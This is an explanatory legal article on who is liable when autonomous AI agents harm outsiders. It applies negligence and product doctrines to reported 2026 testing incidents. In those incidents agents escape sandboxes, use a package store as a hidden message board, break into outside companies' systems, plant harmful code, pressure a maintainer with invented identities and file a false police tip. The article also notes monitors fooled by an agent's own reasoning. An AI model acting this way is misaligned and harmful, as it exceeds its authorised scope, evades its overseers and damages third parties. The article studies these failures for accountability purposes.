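# Operator responsibility for autonomous software: AI agents compared with misconfigured testing tools, industrial machinery and dangerous products

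## Operators, duties and kinds of liability

Operator responsibility for autonomous software is the question of what the person or organisation running a program owed to an outsider who is harmed when the program does something nobody ordered. Legal scholars have written about versions of this question since the early 1990s. It matters more now that companies sell programs that take actions as well as answer questions. Penningtons' *AI liability enters the real world* reports that in 2026 an OpenAI program got out of its controlled environment during a security test and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Courts have decided few such cases, so most of the argument compares this software with things the law already has rules for.

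Suppose a company tells software to tidy its shared files. The software lists the folders, identifies documents that look like duplicates, deletes some and moves others. In one folder it finds a link to a client's storage. The files there look like duplicates too, so it deletes them. Nobody at the company had asked for that or ruled it out.

Software of this sort is an *agent*, meaning that it is built on an AI model and chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. The company is the *operator*, the person or organisation that runs a system and decides what instructions it gets and what it can access. The *maker* is whoever designs, trains or sells the system. A maker that runs its own agent is also the operator. An agent may have several makers. Gabison and Xian (2025) point out in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that firms that sell agents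 mostly take the underlying model from someone else.

*Autonomy* is how much a system decides and does without a person approving each step. A file agent that deletes files as it goes has much more autonomy than one that lists proposed deletions and waits for approval. A *learned system* gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) contrasts a vending machine, where a coin and a button always produce the drink, with a spam filter that forms its own rules from examples of good and bad email.

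Herbosch treats learning as part of what makes AI autonomous, but a system can have one without the other. A nightly script that deletes every file older than a year acts without anyone's approval, although a programmer wrote its only rule. A spam filter that flags messages for a clerk has learned its rules, but the clerk makes every decision. Autonomy and learning also create different difficulties, since an autonomous system acts without a person who might have caught the mistake, while a system that learns has no written rule that someone could have read beforehand.

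### Containing, monitoring and paying

The company could have protected the client's files by running the agent from an account with no access to the client's storage. This is *containment*, which means setting technical limits on what a system can reach, whatever it tries to do. Alternatively, the company could have given someone the job of watching the deletions and the power to halt them. This is *monitoring*, which means watching a system closely enough, and soon enough, to stop it. A log that an employee reads the next morning helps explain what happened, but by then the files are gone. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses "monitoring" more loosely, for tracking alone, and so concludes that monitoring identifies problems but neither penalises nor prevents them.

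A company sets the agent's boundary more or less once, and the boundary fails if it is in the wrong place. The duty to watch the agent costs money for every hour the agent runs, and it fails when attention lapses.

The duties to contain and monitor an agent concern what the operator does before any harm occurs, and are separate from the duty to pay afterwards. In Kolt's account, liability aims to compensate the people whom agents harm and to give those who build and run agents a reason to be careful. A legal system may make an operator pay even if the operator contained and monitored its agent impeccably. It may also require no payment from an operator that did neither, for instance because the victim cannot prove that better precautions would have made any difference.

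### Negligence and the Hand formula

*Negligence* is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable precautions. It is the default route to compensation where no contract covers the loss. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the law compensates.

A *duty of care* is the legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. According to Herbosch, an operator may owe this duty because of its relationship to the victim, as a doctor does to a patient, and there is also a general duty of reasonable care wherever there is a risk of physical harm to others. Running an agent does not by itself create a duty. The company and its client have a contract, which will probably settle the matter between them. If the agent had wiped a stranger's files, the stranger would have a weaker claim, because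 courts sometimes restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss.

Causation has a factual part and a legal part. The factual test is whether the loss would have happened "but for" the breach. The legal test is whether an intervening event, such as another person's free decision, broke the chain from breach to harm. The Law Gazette, covering an English expert statement, reported that "liability gaps" may arise where a claimant has to prove causation through an autonomous system's decision.

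Most disputes are about breach, and therefore about how much precaution is reasonable. American discussions of this question usually start with a harbour accident. On 4 January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke away from a Manhattan pier with five others, shortly after men from a tug had adjusted its mooring lines. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in it, and it sank. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before the breakaway, and nobody was on board to notice the leak.

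The judge Learned Hand wrote the appeal court's opinion. The owner's duty to guard against a breakaway, wrote Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break loose (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L, for loss), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who skips a precaution is at fault if

B < P × L

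that is, if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm times the loss. This is the Hand formula. The quantities shift with the circumstances. A coming storm raises the probability, and so does a crowded harbour where tugs are constantly moving barges about. The burden includes the fact that an attendant has to go ashore sometimes. Hand put no figure on any of the three, and the actual ruling was narrow: in a busy wartime harbour in January, the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the attendant had an excuse.

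Two details of the case bear on software. First, Hand held that mooring a barge properly does not always excuse leaving it unattended, so an owner who had contained the danger might still have to monitor it. Second, the court reduced the owner's damages only for the part of the harm that the attendant's absence caused. An attendant could not have prevented the breakaway, because the tug's men would have ignored any protest, so the owner recovered in full for the propeller damage. But an attendant would have called for help, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

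Herbosch applies the test to agents. Relying on an agent may be acceptable if the cost of more training or oversight would be out of proportion to the improvement. This makes explicit, as the bare formula does not, that the cost of a measure should be compared with the expected loss that measure would remove, which may be much less than the whole expected loss.

A person can only weigh dangers they could have expected. Harm is *foreseeable* if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected harm of that kind. Herbosch argues that only the category of harm has to be foreseeable. On that view, it is enough to foresee that software with permission to delete files may delete the wrong ones, even if the company could not have guessed that its agent would follow that particular link. Kolt is less sure that a foreseeability requirement suits agents at all, because their behaviour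 is so unpredictable.

### Liability without fault and liability for others

*Strict liability* is liability for harm however careful the defendant was, but it still gives the defendant a reason to take care. On Herbosch's economic account, someone who must pay for all the harm will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent, and will pay compensation for the rest. The operator therefore makes Hand's comparison privately in advance, whereas under negligence a court makes it afterwards. Compared with negligence, strict liability shifts the cost of accidents that were not worth preventing from the victim to the operator. It also gives the operator a reason to run the agent less often, which negligence may fail to do, since an operator that takes due care each time owes nothing however often it runs the agent.

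English law currently imposes little strict liability for software. The main guide is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding statement published in July 2026 by a panel of lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. According to Freshfields' summary, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the statute on defective products is likely to apply mainly where AI forms part of a physical product. In other cases, if no one is at fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", so the victim bears the loss.

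*Vicarious liability* is one party's liability for a wrong that another party, such as an employee, committed. If an employee carelessly gives the file agent access to the client's storage, the company may have to pay even if it was not careless itself. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the English doctrine does not cover an AI tool's conduct, because the wrongdoer must be a legal person who is itself liable, and software is not a legal person. Gabison and Xian distinguish vicarious liability from negligent hiring and negligent supervision, which are the employer's own faults. An operator could commit close equivalents of both by choosing an agent unfit for the job or by failing to supervise it.

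### Four answers

If the company upgrades to an agent that acts without approval, does the company owe outsiders more than it did when a clerk confirmed every deletion?

On one view, an operator's duty rises with the software's autonomy, because each approval step was a safeguard and an operator who removes one has to put something in its place. The taskforce comes close to this view. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes it as saying that much will depend on "the level of autonomy and the degree of supervision" that someone exercised or should have exercised. But that passage only lists autonomy among the relevant facts, which is a weaker claim than saying the duty grows with it.

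Herbosch takes the contrary view that using an agent leaves the standard of diligence unchanged, so a doctor who relies on one must do what a reasonably competent doctor would do in the circumstances. Kolt cites a related principle from the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who hold that nobody should get a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one. Their principle rules out a lower duty but not a higher one. The two positions may differ less in practice than they seem to, because an unchanged standard can still call for different precautions if removing the clerk alters the probability of harm.

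The third answer is to hold the operator liable without fault, instead of measuring how careful it was. The best argument for this concerns people who never chose to deal with the agent, such as Herbosch's example of a cyclist who does not know that the approaching car drives itself. Leaving the loss with the cyclist does not improve safety, because there is nothing for the cyclist to do differently. Herbosch nonetheless considers strict liability for operators too inflexible, and argues that what an operator owes should depend on what the maker told it and on how complex the system is. Operators may also run fewer useful agents than would be good for everyone if they pay for all of the harm while the public enjoys many of the benefits.

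Finally, responsibility may pass from operator to maker. Pinsent Masons reads the taskforce as saying that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. The taskforce's wording is "developer and/or deployer", which does not rule out the operator's liability. Gabison and Xian set out the economic argument that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost, and that a user often can neither detect a defect in an agent nor change how it works. They also record the objection that makers cannot anticipate what their customers will do with an agent, and so cannot quantify the risk. In the case of the files, the company left the client's storage connected, and the maker could not have known that the storage existed.

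A legal system can combine these answers. Herbosch would let an involuntary victim claim against both maker and operator.

### What an analogy has to show

There are five competing comparisons for an AI agent, each with its own liability rule: a misconfigured security-testing tool, industrial machinery, a dangerous activity, an employee or animal, and a defective product. No authority has settled which one applies. The American Law Institute, whose *Restatements* summarise American common law, approved a project on civil liability for AI in October 2024, and its page for *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists a meeting on a draft in June 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce in England expects courts to adapt existing doctrines incrementally, by analogy.

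Any two things resemble each other in some respect, so resemblance alone doesn't justify applying the same rule to both. An argument by analogy requires stating the rule and the reason for it, then checking whether that reason holds in the new case. A difference between the cases counts against the analogy only if it affects whether the reason applies.

Hand's opinion illustrates the method. It reviews about a century of decisions on unattended vessels, which reached conflicting results. In *The Sadie*, it was a fault to leave a barge with nobody aboard despite storm warnings. In *The Trenton*, the attendant was not at fault for leaving for the night, although a storm then arose, because no danger was apparent when he left. Hand concluded that there could be no general rule about absence, because liability had always depended on the danger and the burden of guarding against it, rather than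 on absence itself.

Under the same check, the file agent's choice to follow the link is not a good reason to free the company from liability, even though it looks like an independent decision. The maker of a knife is not generally liable when a criminal stabs someone with it, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. But the victim can sue the criminal, whereas nobody can sue the agent. The taskforce discusses the knife as an example of misuse and treats autonomous acts differently. Freshfields quotes its conclusion that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for such acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) reports a comparison with a child, whose limited autonomy does not usually break the chain even when the child acts deliberately.

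Kolt describes a similar dispute over whether an AI agent is an agent in the legal sense, someone who acts on behalf of another, the principal. Matthew Scherer sees a close fit, since agency law already allows for agents who use their own discretion and even defy instructions. Simon Chesterman replies that agency law assumes the agent is responsible in its own right, and that it releases the principal when the agent exceeds its authority. AI agents do resemble legal agents in using discretion, but releasing the principal makes sense only if someone else can be held responsible. Otherwise, as Matthew Oliver argues in a passage Kolt also quotes, operators could escape liability by failing to control the programs they run.

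## What the operators did in the AI testing incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents under test broke into, or tried to interfere with, outsiders' computer systems. OpenAI ran some of these tests, Anthropic and a contractor ran others, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines new models, also ran some. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have published dated accounts of what their staff did, including the choices about containment and monitoring that a negligence claim would depend on. The operators wrote these accounts themselves and had reasons to present themselves well, so their admissions deserve more weight than their excuses.

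Most of the tests were *cyber evaluations*, in which an agent tries to break into a practice target to show how much harm the model could do. Commercial models usually come with *classifiers*, filters that detect and block dangerous activity. A test with the classifiers on would mostly measure the classifiers, so all three organisations ran their agents without them. That choice was defensible, but it meant that outsiders were protected only by whatever containment and monitoring remained. Unlike using classifiers, monitoring an agent doesn't make it worse at attacking the practice target, and neither, usually, does cutting it off from the internet.

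### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's evaluation, ExploitGym, consisted of 898 exercises in attacking software. The agents worked in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet connection. But they could use an internal store of software packages, and the store could reach the internet. The agents eventually got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the store. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated".

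OpenAI also made the test unusually demanding. It let some agents do far more reasoning than its products allow, and it included 198 exercises that none of its models had ever solved and that may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed when they later began messaging each other about their work. The agents that did most of the damage ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, played a smaller part.

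In May, two months before the break-in, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in the package store, according to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The store became an improvised message board, and on 26 May some agents used the store to get onto the internet. An internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access at about that time, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that the board existed or why it mattered.

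On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the package store both as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI's later reconstruction shows that agents had taken administrator control of the store the day before, which the staff had missed.

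Responders discovered this control only on 5 July, after the agents' heavy traffic had put the store out of service. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they knew about and rebuilt it. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents had internet access again through another route.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems looking for answers to the test. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to a single server to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

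Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems, and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about a different problem, agents interfering with OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating that, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July they connected the agents to the breach. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after the 12:03 alert. By then agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

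OpenAI concedes in the technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its shorter account published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should have" instead. The difference could matter in a negligence claim, because "should" comes close to meaning that a careful operator would have responded earlier, and not only that an earlier response was possible. But both accounts mention hindsight, whereas a court would ask what OpenAI knew or ought to have known at the time.

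A claimant would also have to prove causation, which is hard for the advice of 27 June. OpenAI shut the store down eight days later, but agents found a new way out within about a day of the restart. Stopping the run in June would have helped only if staff had used the pause to work out what the agents were doing. A response in May would have been more likely to make a difference. The agents that set up a new message board in July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the unintended internet access were available, so closing both in May might have changed what the model learned.

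OpenAI had further safeguards that it did not apply to these evaluations. After the incident, it repeated the test with the standing instructions and the *harness* from its products. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, carries out its commands and returns the results. With both, the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The omission therefore mattered, but it was not necessarily careless, because instructions to behave cautiously might also have changed what the test measured.

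The same excuse doesn't apply to monitoring, because OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may overstate what the July version would have caught, because OpenAI refined its monitoring methods with knowledge of this incident.

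### Anthropic and Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic began on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and had identified three incidents by 24 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search covered 141,006 runs. Across six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations, one of which was affected in four of the runs.

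The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which an agent gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a practice machine to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular, an outside firm, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the agent in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open, and neither company knew.

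The prompt also lacked a *scope*, the list of systems a test may touch and actions it may take, so it set no limits on where the agent could look for the data. In some runs the agent, which had a live connection and an assignment to attack something, could not reach its practice target and looked elsewhere.

One agent stole credentials and user data from a company and deleted records. In another run, an agent put harmful code on a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen outside systems ran the code, including one belonging to a security company, and the agent used that company's credentials to get further in. The remaining agent scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

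By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic and Irregular hadn't noticed either, although the earliest incident dated from April. In its fuller assessment of 9 September, Anthropic says each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone checking every few hours would have had a fair chance of seeing an attack under way.

Anthropic says either company could have checked every path to the internet before the tests began, watched the logs live, and read the records more thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that for most evaluations it ran automated reviews on only a sample of the records after the fact. It had spent the spring strengthening security elsewhere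 in the company, but that work had left out evaluations, especially those in other firms' environments.

The arrangement also split the operator's role. Anthropic decided what the agent was told, and Irregular built the environment that determined what it could reach. Each could reasonably have expected the other to check the connection, which may be why it stayed open for months. Anthropic has said that it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. This is not an admission of legal liability, and it would not settle how a court divided the loss between the two companies.

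In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set of runs that the first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, again in a test that Irregular had built. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million records only after this discovery. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

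This result is reassuring, but Anthropic also tried a newer set of monitors on the incidents, and they raised no alarm in the software-library case because they classified the environment as simulated based on the agent's written reasoning. A reviewer that relies on an agent's written account of its conduct can make the same mistake as the agent.

Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been sealed as intended. The evidence that a clearer prompt would have prevented them is more mixed. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the incidents with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the software-library case, behaved much the same when given clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, unless that evidence was unambiguous. A written scope would probably have prevented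 some of the harm, but an operator could not have relied on it.

On 30 July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to a failure of the harness and operations than of the model. By September, it had concluded that the models had explained away strong evidence that their targets were real and had acted recklessly. This change is relevant to the dispute over whether such agents have gone "rogue", but it doesn't alter what Anthropic and Irregular did or failed to do.

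### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI deliberately left the internet connection open because its agents needed to download tools and it wanted to know what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It ran one security challenge 122 times on seven models, with the developers' classifiers off. In ten of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

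AISI had not told the agents to avoid interfering with outsiders, because it thought models with safety training did not need that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that the challenge could not be solved within the permitted limits. AISI doubts that these omissions and errors fully explain the misbehavior, since it also occurred in some runs where the agents had all the instructions they needed.

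Nobody was monitoring the runs for this kind of behaviour as they happened. The actions began on 25 July, and on the morning of 28 July AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff were reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. OpenAI's responders took more than five hours on 19 July to begin stopping theirs. AISI handled the alert well, but the actions had gone unnoticed for three days before it.

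AISI ran the test only days after OpenAI's disclosure, and after Anthropic had halted its own cyber evaluations. AISI accepts that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It already had fine-grained network controls on all its other evaluations, so adding them here would probably have been only a modest burden. AISI has since begun adding them, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer AISI's standard practice in cyber tests.

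AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, so a negligence claim would probably fail, however weak the precautions were. AISI takes little credit for this, saying that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on the vigilance of people outside AISI. An operator in that position escapes liability because other people were careful.

AISI operated the models but did not make them, and their makers had agreed to let it run them without classifiers. As a condition of that kind of access, Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to block the internet by default, verify the block before each evaluation, state the scope in the prompt and monitor runs live. A court might in future treat published practices like these as evidence of what a reasonable tester does, but it would be unfair to hold anyone to them for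 a test in July.

### A health portal and a police website

In two other cases, nobody had told the agent to attack anything, so the needs of security testing cannot explain what happened. In one, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent was working on a health research task and opened non-public files as well as public ones. The portal holds non-sensitive material such as spending data, according to Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the intrusion in late September and said the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese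 reveals* (2026).

The harm seems to have been slight, and most of the criticism concerned the delay. OpenAI notified Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). That was 12 weeks after the event. Delays in Canberra also contributed to the wait for a public announcement, according to emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

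Anthropic published more cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In these, Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites or submitted forms it should have left alone, and some of the sites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic rates the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less serious than the break-ins. It notified each agency and briefed the White House.

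On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had assigned the model to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its October report as persistence, meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop, but the false tip fits that description poorly. An agent told to perform made-up tasks on random live pages will sooner or later send made-up information to real people. The simplest precaution would have been to use copies of the pages or to block the agent from submitting forms.

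The website's system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), more than two months after it was submitted. Had the tip looked more plausible, investigators could have spent that time on a false lead. Warning the victim late is a separate failing from not containing the agent, because it deprives the victim of the chance to limit the damage.

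The table compares the operators' decisions. A dash marks a detail that has not come out.

| Incident | Who ran the system | Which limits were off | Who was watching | Who detected it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | OpenAI | Classifiers and other product safeguards | General security monitoring; no monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Hugging Face on its own systems; OpenAI through a separate internal alert | 8 days from the first break-in to OpenAI's alert, 9 to the link |
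| Three organisations, from April | Anthropic (prompt) and Irregular (environment) | Classifiers; internet open by mistake; no scope in the prompt | Nobody live; reviews of a sample afterwards | Anthropic, searching old records | April to 24 July for the earliest |
| Fourth case, January | Anthropic and Irregular | As above | As above | Anthropic, gathering records for METR | January to August |
| Software project and other targets, 25–28 July | AISI | Classifiers; internet open on purpose; no rules for conduct online | General security monitoring only | AISI's security team | Up to 3 days to the alert, then about an hour to contain |
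| Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI | – | – | OpenAI, which told the agency | 12 weeks to notification |
| False police tip, 18 July | Anthropic | Agent able to submit forms on live websites | – | Anthropic, which told the police | 81 days to notification |

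## The agent as a misconfigured security-testing tool

In *penetration testing*, companies hire security specialists to attack their real systems with the methods a criminal would use, so that the companies can find and fix the weak points. The owner's permission separates the tester from a criminal, and the profession has built its working rules around it. Most of the 2026 incidents occurred in tests that resembled this work, and some security specialists argue that the operators neglected its ordinary rules. They regard an AI agent as a powerful testing tool and hold that whoever set up the tool is responsible when it attacks the wrong network.

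### How testers divide responsibility

Two guides describe the usual practice. One is a technical guide from NIST, the American standards agency. The other is *Pre-engagement Interactions*, a chapter of the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), which draws on the experience of working testers.

Under both, testing starts only after someone with authority has approved it in writing. PTES calls the signed document a "Permission to Test". It states the scope, confirms that the customer knows what the testers will do, and includes a waiver in which the customer agrees not to hold the tester liable if systems crash. The waiver binds only the customer, so an outsider whose server crashes keeps whatever claim the law gives.

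NIST says the plan should define the scope by listing the network addresses of permitted systems and naming systems that are off limits, such as a payroll database the organisation cannot do without. The plan should also list forbidden actions, such as creating or changing files, in a way that "leaves no room for interpretation".

A list of addresses protects outsiders only if it is accurate. PTES therefore tells testers to confirm that the customer owns every target, including the mail server and the hardware that runs the website, which companies often outsource. It asks testers to imagine breaking into a machine and later learning that it belonged to a hospital or a government agency. A customer cannot consent on behalf of its cloud provider, so the provider must also agree.

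The *rules of engagement* govern how testers may attack the targets within the test's scope. NIST (2008) defines them as detailed guidelines and constraints for a test, which the parties establish before it begins. The rules usually set the testing hours, since some customers allow attacks only outside the working day. PTES recommends a list of emergency contacts with two ways of reaching each person at any time. Everyone on the list gets a copy, so the target can also call the testers. The plan should also cover what happens when something goes wrong. For example, NIST wants it to specify whether the testers stop if they come across a real intruder, when they may start again and on whose authority.

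Instructions of that kind would have helped OpenAI's on-call staff, who on 27 June advised against stopping the run. If the rules had required the run to end after any contact outside the listed systems, the staff would not have had to decide. An emergency contact list would have helped less, because it covers only the parties to a test, and Hugging Face, which was not a party, had nobody to call.

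Testers who go outside the agreed scope anyway are responsible for doing so. PTES warns individual testers not to expect their firm to take the blame for laws they break in the countries where the target servers are. NIST suggests that an outside testing firm should accept some of the risk, and may have to pay for damage to the organisation it tests. Neither guide is law or makes the tester strictly liable. A tester who checked an address properly but got a false answer from the client would have a reasonable defence to a negligence claim.

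It makes sense to hold the tester responsible, because the tester picks the targets and can easily check who owns them. The owner of a system hit by mistake has not agreed to the test and cannot tell it from a crime. The same reasons apply to an organisation that uses an AI agent to attack practice targets. But testers also answer for their tools because an ordinary scanner scans only the targets someone gives it, so a scan of the wrong network can always be traced to a person's mistake. That is less obvious when an agent attacks a system outside the test.

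### What "rogue" leaves out

Adriel Desautels, who runs the penetration-testing company Netragard, argues in *AI Didn't Go Rogue* (2026) that at OpenAI "the harness failed". In this account, a model only produces text and can act only through a harness, which OpenAI built. OpenAI also turned off the classifiers, asked for advanced exploitation, and left a link to the outside through a type of program with a long record of security flaws. Desautels finds no sign in OpenAI's disclosure that anyone told the agents to leave other companies alone. A human tester would have understood this without being told, because stealing the answers defeats the purpose of a test. An operator therefore has to spell out some limits for an agent that a person would not need to be told.

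Desautels also makes a much more doubtful claim, that models cannot reason and just try one memorised technique after another at high speed. Netragard sells tests by human experts, so it has a commercial reason to belittle the competition, and the claim is hard to reconcile with agents that found previously unknown flaws in the package store. The argument about responsibility doesn't depend on this claim, because OpenAI made the same choices about filters and scope whether or not its models can reason.

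Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, likewise blames the company for neglecting "very basic engineering practices". Khlaaf calls the talk of autonomy a "convenient framing" because it excuses OpenAI and makes its models look unstoppable. The law professor Kate Klonick makes a similar complaint in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), writing that OpenAI's apology "doubles as an advertisement". Klonick prefers the description "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", which comes from Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits.

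Cal Newport, a computer scientist, attributes the episode to "sloppiness". ExploitGym tests whether agents can get round restrictions and break into servers, so Newport does not think the agents went rogue by doing both. People who program with these models check the models' plans because they know the plans can be strange. The test deliberately left out that check because it measured what agents could do alone. Newport thinks OpenAI should therefore have set up the surrounding limits more carefully than usual, but was less careful.

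These writers dislike the word "rogue" because it leaves people out of the story. Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher quoted by the security company Bitdefender, objects that it lets the speaker "skip the part" where OpenAI removed its own cybersecurity blocks. Ahmed (2026) argues in *‘Going rogue’* that if the public believes agents act autonomously, it loses sight of people's responsibility for what they build. Ahmed quotes Kate Crawford, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California, who had spoken earlier in the year of "accountability laundering", in which designer, deployer, client and user each point to somebody else.

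Some objectors overcorrect. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, whom Ahmed also quotes, said that in Anthropic's case the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Anthropic told its agents to break into a practice machine, but not to put harmful code on a public software library, as one of them did. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues more carefully that the agents' actions in OpenAI's later disclosures, including the Australian one, were unexpected but apparently not restricted. Even if the actions were a surprise, one can still ask why they were not restricted.

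Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, accepts only half of the argument. In *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked*, Mogull (2026) writes that the model did "precisely what we asked it to do", but considers this a textbook failure of *alignment*, the effort to make a model pursue what its developers actually want. Mogull expects such failures to grow more serious as models become more capable, but defends the decision to turn off the classifiers and accuses nobody of negligence in handling the incident. Haggstrom goes further in *Going rogue*, calling the break-in the "clearest warning shot so far" that AI is approaching catastrophically dangerous levels of agency and intelligence.

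The two camps disagree less about the operator than their different terms suggest. A model may have dangerous tendencies, and its operator may also have been careless. Anthropic has in effect said both about its own incidents. An operator that knew about its model's dangerous tendencies had more reason to take precautions.

The choice of word may matter more for legislation. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and build the means to shut down their systems. Klonick regards a kill switch as a remedy for an over-powerful machine, but thinks the evidence points to ordinary firms cutting corners, which calls for outside audits of containment, compulsory incident reports and clear liability to third parties. OpenAI's response in June supports this view, since its staff were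 able to stop the run but decided not to.

Netragard's *OpenAI's Australian Medicare Breach* (2026) faults, in its summary, the victim's weak security as well as OpenAI's "sloppy harness". The ease of the break-in would not excuse a human tester who broke into the wrong company's network. Weak security might at most reduce the damages, much as the attendant's absence reduced what the owner of the *Anna C* could recover.

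### Scans, a worm and a trading system

Software with no discretion has caused accidents for decades, and people have looked for the fault in how someone used it.

A *ping sweep*, one of the mildest tools a tester has, sends a short message to every address in a range to see which machines reply. Someone ran one on a live industrial network that controlled nine-foot robotic arms. One arm, whose controller was on standby, started moving and swung through 180 degrees. The person in the room happened to be out of reach. At a chip factory, a ping sweep meant only to take inventory froze a control system and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. A gas utility hired consultants to test its office network, and they strayed into a part connected to the pipeline controls. The controls locked up, and the utility could not send gas for four hours.

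Only the consultants at the gas utility went outside their scope. The two sweeps ran on the networks they were meant for, and did damage because old industrial equipment can react badly to traffic that an office computer ignores. Testers therefore need to know what their methods will do to each target, as well as having a correct list of targets. Nobody would say that the scanner had gone rogue, although its operators were as surprised as OpenAI's.

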